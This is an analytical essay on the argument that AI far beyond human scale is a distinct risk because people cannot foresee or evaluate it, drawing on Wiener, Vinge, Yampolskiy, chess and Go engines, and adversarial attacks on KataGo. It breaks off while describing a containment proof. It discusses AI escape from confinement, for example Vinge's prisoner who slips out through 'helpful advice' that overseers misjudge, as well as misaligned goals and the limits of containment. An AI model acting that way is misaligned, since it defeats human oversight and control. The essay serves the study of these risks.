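# Whether AI far beyond human scale poses a distinct kind of risk: the argument from incomprehensibility

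## The argument from incomprehensible scale, step by step

The scale argument claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to do far more thinking than any person would be dangerous in a way that a human-level AI is not, because people could neither foresee what it would do nor evaluate whether its plans and results were good. Scale means how much thinking a system can do, whether through speed, number of copies or quality of thought, and the differences between these matter. A human-level AI is about as able as one person across most mental tasks, while a superintelligence outperforms large organised groups of human experts on nearly all tasks. No one has built a superintelligence, so the argument concerns a hypothetical machine, although people can test parts of the argument on existing machines.

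The argument goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of play. He granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but worried that if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, criticism comes too late, as when a car hits the wall before the driver can brake. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones. Good wrote of these later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He still thought that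 human survival depended on building the first one early. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Good had added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but Vinge replied that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

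### The four steps

Later writers added to these claims, and together they make an argument of four steps:

1. People cannot foresee the actions of a system whose scale is far beyond their own.
2. When such a system shows people its plans, they cannot evaluate them.
3. The safeguards that people use on one another, on firms and on human-level AI depend on foreseeing or on evaluating.
4. Those safeguards therefore fail for such a system, which makes it a distinct kind of risk.

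The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gave step 1 a plain form. Nobody, he held, can predict precisely and consistently which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even somebody who knows its final goals. "Precisely and consistently" is a real limit on the claim. Yampolskiy allows that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance, and he reprints replies from writers who think that a good deal stays predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing ones to behave in some respects as economic theory predicts. Michael Nielsen answered Vinge that the laws of physics at least exclude some futures. Step 1 is therefore easier to accept for the details of what a system does than for where it ends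 up. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, has a name for the resulting state of mind, Vingean uncertainty: being unsure of a smarter agent's moves while being confident of the outcome it will reach. (An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal.)

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Someone who could never have guessed a safe's combination can still see whether the door opens. A defender of step 2 has to show that people can be unable to evaluate a plan, as well as unable to predict it. The strongest version of this claim is strong uncontainability, in which people would not recognise an agent's winning plan as one even if they saw it in advance. Wiener's point about timing supports a weaker version, in which people might be able to evaluate the plan in a month but have only an afternoon.

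Step 3 has had the least attention. Yampolskiy asserts that unpredictability would defeat certain standard safety tools. For the law, he relies on the legal writer Bathaee, who argued that legislators can hardly deter effects that nobody can predict, and that people who use such algorithms could leave others to bear the costs of injuries they don't have the money to pay for. Many familiar safeguards do depend on evaluation or foresight. An auditor has to evaluate accounts, and whoever drafts a safety code has to foresee the accidents it is meant to prevent. But other safeguards seem to need neither. An employer who gives a new clerk a small budget caps the loss without knowing what the clerk will do, and a locked door stops burglars whose plans nobody knows.

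Vinge responded to the engineer Eric Drexler's version of this reply. Drexler proposed confining superhuman machines physically or building rules into them, so that people could examine the results and use them safely. Vinge answered the first proposal by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that also happened to open the door. The prisoner escapes because the masters misjudge the advice, so confinement also depends on people's ability to evaluate what the system tells them, at least once they act on it. A sealed box with no output would avoid this objection but be useless to its owners. Vinge's objection to rules was that any strict enough for safety would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition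 would favour the rivals. That may be right, but it is a point about incentives and would hold even for machines that people understood completely.

### Two hidden premises

The four steps alone give no reason to expect harm. An airline passenger cannot predict or evaluate what the pilot does in a storm, but is still safe because the pilot also wants to land safely. To show that failed safeguards would lead to danger, the argument must also assume that the system's aims differ from people's and that it has the means to act on them.

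The case for the premise about aims does not depend on great scale. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owners with unsalable bottles before they learn that they should have stopped it six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight from war games and, because the scoring rules do not match what the country wants, wins on points at the cost of national survival. Neither machine is cleverer than its owner. Wiener's advice was to be sure that the purpose put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also linked ability to control, arguing that owners want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

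Yampolskiy goes further. He writes that an agent can have any final goal, but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. This is a large claim, and he supports the part about a single drive with only a citation.

Bostrom disagreed with Vinge. He argued that because people will make the first superintelligences, they can influence what those systems value, and those values will then determine what the world looks like. If he is right, whether a system is reassuring or alarming depends on its aims, however baffling its moves. Much of the disagreement about incomprehensible AI is about whether people can know and set a system's aims. Incomprehension matters mainly because it makes a mistake about those aims hard to catch.

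A system also needs the means to act on the world, such as a network connection, money, machines, or people who will follow its advice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stresses that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system. It also lists law and the available interfaces to the world among the factors besides computing power that will matter greatly. Vinge's thought experiment about the prisoner suggests that very little access may be enough if the prisoner is fast and someone is listening, but Vinge assumed that outcome.

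### Three meanings of "distinct"

Writers who call the risk distinct may mean any of three things, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another:

- A new way of causing harm. The system does damage by a route that no person, firm or human-level AI could have taken.
- The failure of safeguards that otherwise work. The harm may be as ordinary as theft, but the audit that would expose a human thief finds nothing wrong.
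- The same harm made larger or likelier. A fraud that one person could commit once happens in a million places on the same morning.

As it stands, Step 4 supports only the claim about safeguards. To show that a system could cause harm in a new way, a writer has to say something about what the system could do, not only what people could understand. That is difficult to do in detail, because a writer who can describe the new route has to that extent foreseen it. The claim that harm would be larger or more likely is the easiest of these to establish and has the least to do with incomprehension. Greater size doesn't make a harm a new kind of harm, but it may defeat safeguards, as when a flood tops a levee that held against every smaller one, or when there are too many ordinary frauds for auditors to handle.

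### Speed, numbers and quality

How far people could follow a system depends on how it exceeds them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, using the book's definition, describes the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a brain running at ten thousand times biological speed, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (quoted on organism.earth). EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the second as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much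 more intelligent".

Firms are the closest familiar example of the collective form. LessWrong's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, because the work divides into pieces that one person can handle, but it can't write an operating system in one minute, however many employees it has. Bostrom reserved the word "superintelligence" for groups far more powerful than any firm.

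Vinge had made a similar distinction twenty years earlier. He called a merely faster mind "weak" superhumanity and doubted that speed alone would produce the "strong" kind. A dog's mind, run fast enough to experience a thousand years of a dog's life, might never reach a single human insight.

These differences matter for step 2. A person could have had every thought that a speed superintelligence has, so a patient reader with a full record could eventually follow it. The problem there is the one Wiener described. With a collective superintelligence, each piece of work may be easy to check, but the whole is too big for anyone to read. Only greater quality of thought would leave people unable to evaluate a plan however long they had. So the strongest version of step 2 requires a gap in quality. Evidence about fast or numerous systems supports a weaker version, in which people could evaluate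 the plan but don't do so in time.

The distinction may not last. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, records his view that any of the forms could eventually produce the others. A fast enough mind, for example, could do the research needed to build a better one. The contribution of sheer numbers is less certain. One commenter on the summary claimed to have found that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by as much, so that extra researchers added almost nothing. Others thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one of them admitted knowing of no evidence that could decide between the explanations.

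### How large the gap could be

Genewein and colleagues offer the most concrete definitions. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is what "human-level AI" means here. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Programs that excel in a single field, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, do not qualify. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

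The proposed definition of ASI compares it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a very large corporation, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group, and would work perhaps ten or more times faster. The definition fixes the date because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise rise as technology improved. In the extreme case, the humans could first build an ASI and then use it to solve the problem. A system that only matched individual experts in all areas would fall somewhere between the two definitions.

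This high bar supports step 2 in a way the original paper does not discuss. People already live with the output of groups of that size. No one person can evaluate everything a research field produces in ten years, so the field's members evaluate one another's work. A superintelligence would exceed the abilities of the whole field, including its collective ability to check work.

One reason to think systems could grow that far is the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The same authors estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms each year do the same work with about a third of the computation. The product of these trends is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective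 compute by ten billion. In principle, that is enough to run ten billion copies of a system for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

They caution that each factor is uncertain, that the uncertainties compound, and that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower, although most published estimates are higher than theirs. If spending stops growing, they calculate that the cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a billion-dollar job would cost just under a thousand dollars after ten years. But more advanced systems may need so much more computation that they use up the savings. Most importantly for the scale argument, the estimate measures compute rather than ability. If each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computation, tenfold growth produces only slow, steady progress. The estimate is fairly direct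 evidence about how many copies people could run, but much weaker evidence about quality of thought.

A rough calculation illustrates the effect of numbers and speed alone. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, for 50 years, or about 1.5 billion words in total. Now suppose a million copies of an AI model each write 100 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one, so this is about 75 words). Together they produce 1.5 billion words in about 20 seconds, and one second of their output would take the person two and a half years to read. The calculation measures only volume, not danger, since a million copies writing harmless text would be just as impossible to keep up with. The reader could also sample the text or have another program summarise it, but anyone relying on a summary has to judge whether it is any good.

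Genewein and colleagues describe current AI systems as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as human-level AI. Their examples of superhuman performance from 2026 include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. Many other mental tasks may still need people.

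## Chess and Go programs: unforeseen moves and expected results

Board games are where people have the longest experience with machines that outplay them, so chess and Go are a good test of step 1 of the scale argument, the claim that people cannot foresee the actions of a system far beyond their own scale. The programs exceed people in speed, since they examine far more positions than anyone could. They probably exceed people in quality too, since the newer ones have taught themselves ideas that no player had described. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so it is easy to check whether people who did not foresee the moves still foresaw the result.

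### Why a weaker player cannot predict every move

Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI, argues that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they gave up the ability to predict all its moves when they made a program stronger than themselves. Vinge's principle is the general claim that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach. Yampolskiy later built a proof on the same reasoning, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used chess programs to illustrate his argument that systems which reason more are harder to predict.

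The principle rules out predicting every move, but not predicting most of them. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where a careful child already plays perfectly and no program can do better. It also concerns only people without machine help. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could in principle find Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. The reader granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, so Wiener's worry about understanding that comes too late still applies.

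A quicker method would be to run a second copy of the program on the same position. That works in chess because the program responds to nearly nothing except the position. Copying the surroundings of a system that acts in the world would be much harder.

### RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win and could be fairly confident that it would succeed against most people. This is Vingean uncertainty, in which confidence about the outcome goes up as confidence about the moves goes down. This seems odd at first, because a game's moves determine its outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

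Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves before it moves. Even a poor player can make well-calibrated forecasts, in which moves given a 5% chance are played about 5% of the time. When there are 20 legal moves, for example, the player can give each one 5%. Now suppose a second opponent, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to the player's forecasts. If the player thinks there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will castle, RandomBlue castles with a probability of 30%. On every turn the player assigns the same probabilities to both opponents' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

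The reason is that some of the strange-looking moves on the forecaster's list are brilliant and others are blunders, and the forecaster cannot tell which are which. Deep Blue can usually distinguish them by calculation, whereas RandomBlue draws its moves at random using the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster assigns a tenth of the probability to blunders in each position. RandomBlue's chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is then 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all blunders, although the forecaster gave it the same chance of blundering on each move as RandomBlue.

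So a surprising move should change the forecaster's expectations in opposite directions, depending on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move the forecaster thought unlikely, the forecaster should expect to do worse, because the program has compared the alternatives and rated this move above the one the forecaster thought best. If RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, the random draw has probably picked a bad move, and the forecaster should expect to win sooner. Arbital attributes the difference to a lack of "logical omniscience". The rules of chess determine what follows from each move, but nobody has the computing power to work it all out. Knowing that Deep Blue is good at chess therefore gives the forecaster information that no list of move probabilities contains.

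### The outcome is only as predictable as the goal

All this assumes that the forecaster knows Deep Blue's goal. A spectator might not know whether the program is playing ordinary chess or losing chess, a variant won by the first player to run out of pieces. The spectator could still expect the program to reach its goal, but couldn't predict which side would have pieces left at the end. That forecast is nearly useless, because it would apply equally well to a system that cures diseases and to Wiener's ruinous bottle factory.

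According to Arbital, observers can do somewhat better. People who found a giant alien machine might recognise that its pipes carried something and that its superconducting cables moved electrical power efficiently. They could conclude that something intelligent had designed it for a purpose, without knowing what the purpose was. Observers can also infer a goal from past results. A few games are enough to show that Deep Blue's goal is checkmate. But this inference requires results that people can see and describe, and it assumes that the goal will be the same next time.

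Step 1 is therefore true of moves in chess but mostly false of outcomes. Unforeseen moves are frightening only if something else is wrong, most obviously the system's aims, which the argument assumes differ from people's.

### How certain the result is

Players of chess and Go can say how confident they are of an outcome, because the Elo rating system turns a difference in playing strength into an expected score. With 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player's expected score per game is

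E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A player whose opponent is rated 200 points higher can expect about 0.24 points a game. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program that learned by playing itself, gives roughly a 75/25 split for the same gap. At 800 points the exponent is 2, so the expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01 points a game, which is equivalent to about one win or two draws in a hundred games.

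The gap in Go looks larger still. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, reached 5,185. With a difference of 1,285 rating points, the human would be expected to score about one point in 1,600 games.

Nobody has played those 1,600 games. Ratings far above the human range come from programs playing other programs. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Master beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, and that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 a few months later. A score of 89–11 corresponds to a gap of about 360 points, but three games are too few to show how far ahead of Ke Jie AlphaGo Master was. Chess ratings have the same problem. *Giraffe* put the best engines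 above 3,200 and the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at 2,853, but warned that people and computers had played too few official games to link the two scales accurately. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) likewise warns that a rating of 1,800 earned against one group of opponents is not equivalent to 1,800 earned against another. The exact odds of a program beating a person are therefore extrapolations, though nobody doubts that the best programs would win.

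### Guessing many of the moves

Vinge's principle does not specify how many of a stronger player's moves a weaker one can guess. The simplest measure is the percentage of positions in which a player makes the engine's first-choice move, as defined in *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared engines' choices with the moves of ordinary players. The strongest versions of Leela, an open-source chess engine, matched the human move up to 46% of the time. One version matched it 40% of the time, whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900.

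An amateur therefore plays the engine's move about two times in five without trying to predict it, but would still lose practically every game. This is partly because many chess moves are easy, such as recapturing a piece, and everyone agrees on them. The result depends on the other positions. Errors also accumulate. If each guess had an independent 46% chance of being right, an amateur would get ten in a row right about once in 2,400 attempts. Grandmasters presumably agree with engines more often, but even someone who was right nine times in ten would have only a 1.5% chance of predicting every engine move in a 40-move game.

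A player can also win without closely matching an engine's choices. *Game Intelligence* (2023) analysed more than a million moves from elite chess and scored how far each player fell short of an engine's best choices. Of three world champions, Carlsen came closest at 0.66, followed by Kasparov at 0.71 and Bobby Fischer at 0.75. Fischer was level with the other two on a broader score that also reflects opponents' errors, because his moves seem to have provoked more mistakes.

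### What a head start is worth

The volunteers behind Leela have taken this idea much further. Their "odds bots" start a game without one or more pieces, so the results measure how far extra resources can make up for less skill. For decades, any chess master would have expected to beat any opponent who began without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 such games, played at a slow time limit in November 2025, with prize money so that people would take them seriously. It also gives the bot's record in fast games against leading grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the bot gave up its queen and its opponent only a knight.

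| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move in most games | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700 | 14 points to Xiong's 20 |

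Only Xiong made a plus score in the queen-for-knight contest. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that time limit, and the runner-up lost 25–32. The $300 prize required a plus score over 30 consecutive games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, lost a rook-odds match 9.5–4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had expected the rook to make more of a difference.

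In the slow games, Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. People still had to play almost perfectly to beat it. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as scored by an engine on the website Lichess, and some lost with 90 to 92%. But thinking time helped people a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the bot's level at rook odds is about 600 Elo points lower in slow games than in fast ones, and that an international master rated around 2,400 should break even in a slow game. At knight odds, breaking even takes a strong grandmaster.

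The bots do not play what an engine would normally consider the best moves. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds games, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position to get chances. In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the bots, explains that they maximise the chance of a win or draw against a human of about the strength the handicap implies. Their training lets them roughly predict the moves of human opponents who cannot predict theirs.

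Humans do best against Leela by making the game simpler. In Jerusalem the winners found ways to trade down into winning endgames. A beginner who started with two extra bishops and two extra knights explained in a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* that once most of the pieces are gone, Leela has only a few possible moves, and the human can check that each one is harmless. Vinge's principle fails in simple enough domains, and a player with extra pieces can turn chess into one. According to the same post, the public statistics probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many players copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual.

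The odds games provide evidence both for and against the scale argument. A large enough head start beats superior skill, which supports the idea of limiting the resources available to a capable system. But strong players misjudged how large the head start had to be, and found out by playing. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can be confident who will win from an equal start without knowing how much of an advantage would reverse the result. The odds bots had completed more than a million games by December 2025, but a society that relied on its own advantages over a powerful AI would not have that many chances to practice.

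### Understanding a move afterwards

Step 2 of the scale argument concerns plans that people have already seen. The most famous example from Go is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lee and the commentators had not foreseen the move and were astonished by it, but players later learned that it was good and now regard it as exceptionally strong.

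Surprise can also lead people to the wrong explanation. In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov correctly saw that Deep Blue was playing well, but its play was so unlike what he expected of a computer that he wrongly accused IBM of cheating. He stood by the charge for nearly 20 years. Ke Jie drew a humbler conclusion from his own defeat, saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

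However, people often use another engine to evaluate such moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth measured human play against programs that they hoped were far enough ahead of people to act as a "relatively omniscient" guide. When a commentator explains why a startling move works, a program may well have supplied the verdict first. Relying on engines is reasonable in chess, because their wins show that their verdicts deserve some trust, but it is a weaker kind of evaluation than working out the answer alone.

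Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a chess engine's understanding people can learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and other games, for chess ideas that human players lacked. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for a simple pattern in the program's internal activity that was stronger throughout the selected line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

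Next they discarded any candidate concept that wasn't both teachable and novel. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and kept the concept only if this student then did better on new examples. A concept counted as novel if positions from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than positions from human games did. Selecting a suitable student alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those that had passed the teachability test.

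Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first worked without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. All four improved: from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

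In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks like a waste of time, but its purpose was to provoke the pawn move, which weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Someone who sees the whole line can follow it, though it breaks two rules of thumb that players learn as beginners.

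Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It had four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for odder moves. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. More important for step 2, the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker student could learn, so the result shows that some machine-made knowledge can pass to experts but leaves open how much of the rest could. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world got more than half the puzzles wrong.

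Broader evidence comes from Go, where professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that their decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs arrived. According to a forum summary of the study, *AI makes humans better*, the share of games with innovative strategies rose from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018, and some of the good new moves were not copied from a program.

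The timing might have been a coincidence, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this less likely. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The gain was modest. In another study in the same review, decision quality levelled off about two percentage points higher, with younger players improving more.

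Professionals also play differently. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another, and found that this dependence increased in professional games between 1980 and 2026. The increase began around 2008, when programs were improving but still weaker than professionals, and peaked in the years just after AlphaGo. Players have learned to enter these more complex positions, but human error rates still rise as fights accumulate, whereas the best programs' error rates stay low.

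### A weakness that nobody had noticed

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies when choosing moves. With about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary otherwise plays badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

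The adversary wins with one trick, which is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo only to a degree. When the researchers let it search ten million positions for every move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

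These results contradict the second half of Vingean uncertainty. Someone who knew KataGo's goal and strength, and saw it face an opponent that loses to amateurs, would have been almost certain of the result and almost always wrong. Elo ratings fail here for the same reason. They give each player one number, and no set of numbers can represent a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary.

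KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the trick in progress. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program using a variation of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and new adversaries got past all of them:

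- **More training on known tricks.** KataGo's developers kept adding examples of the attacks. A new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions a move. Another adversary beat the version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games, at a lower search setting, with an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing.
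- **An arms race.** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The defender held up better when it searched more.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a new professional-level program on another design, in case the old design was at fault. It fell to ring attacks as well.

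Human players find the different ring attacks much alike and about equally easy to stop, but the program's training against one did not carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

This shows that a system far more capable than people can have a simple, easily exploited weakness, which is encouraging for anyone who might have to resist one. However, finding the flaw took a machine search and unlimited games against a copy that never changed, and people might not have that kind of access to a dangerous system. The result is also worrying for anyone who relies on such a system. KataGo came out in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games for about three years without anyone exploiting the flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues know. They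 could see that its ordinary play was superb, but they could not tell from that how it would do in positions it had never learned to judge. Step 2 is usually a worry about plans too clever for people to evaluate, but here people failed to evaluate a system whose judgement was poor in one respect.

### What a board leaves out

Foresight is easier in games than elsewhere because the rules fix every possible action in advance. A Go program can place a stone or pass, but it cannot persuade its opponent to resign or change how the players count territory. Even move 37 was one of the legal moves that anyone could have listed beforehand. No such list exists for Vinge's prisoner, who escapes by giving helpful advice.

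The programmers also chose the program's goal, and everyone involved knows what it is. The confident forecasts of who will win all depend on that knowledge. Few goals outside games have a scoring rule as exact as checkmate, and a forecaster who has the goal slightly wrong may be confident of the wrong outcome. People also have little experience of learning from machines outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case in which strategies found by machines have shaped how people solve problems.

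Finally, both players can see the whole board. Cerioli and colleagues chose Go partly for this reason, since information in economies and in nature is incomplete and outcomes are noisy. A Go player who no longer understands an opponent's plan can still count the stones and replay the game afterwards. Someone dealing with a system that moves money between hundreds of accounts may not even know where the money is.

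## Two proofs that superintelligence cannot be predicted or contained

Experience with chess and Go cannot show that people would still fail to foresee a stronger system's actions if they tried harder. Two proofs are meant to show this. Yampolskiy argues that no person can predict a superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can reliably stop one from harming people. Both proofs establish much less than their titles suggest. If they established everything the titles suggest, step 1 of the scale argument would be a theorem and most safeguards would be hopeless.

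### Predicting every decision

Yampolskiy's proof is a version of Vinge's principle, argued by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Like the principle, the proof excludes only complete prediction. It gives no clue about how many decisions people will miss or whether those are the ones that matter. Yampolskiy does suggest a way to measure unpredictability, called Bayesian surprise, which compares what a forecaster believed before an event with what the forecaster believes afterwards. As a rule of thumb, he expects surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He offers no data for this, and the chess results fit it poorly,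 since one version of Leela agreed with weak and strong players equally often. (Agreement on moves is admittedly only a rough substitute for surprise.)

The claim that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be equally smart also needs more support. An accountant who can predict how a superintelligence would fill in a tax return is its equal at tax returns, but perhaps at nothing else. Someone who predicts the system by running a copy of it gets the right answers without being able to work them out. Some decisions are predictable for reasons unrelated to skill, for instance because the owner lets the system buy from only one supplier.

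Even if the proof is sound, it applies to far more than superintelligence. It works just as well for a club player facing the world chess champion, or for any two people when one is smarter than the other. People have always lived among others whom they could not fully predict. Unpredictability also does not require superior ability. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital noting that an AI less competent than people overall could still baffle them by searching among options that they handle badly. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer.

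### The halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues rely on a result from 1936 about ordinary computer programs. Some programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. It is often easy to tell which will happen, but not always. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory from 1742.

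The halting problem is to find a single method that can always determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such method exists. To see why, suppose that somebody has written a perfect tester. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the tester on its own code, loops forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will loop forever. The tester is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect. The second program needs only a copy of the tester and a few extra lines of code, so the proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent.

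### A program that finishes and then does harm

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether there could be a similar test for harm. It would take any program, together with the data that the program receives from the world, and work out whether running it would harm people. A containment system could then block every program that failed. To prove that no such test can always be right, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which does two things:

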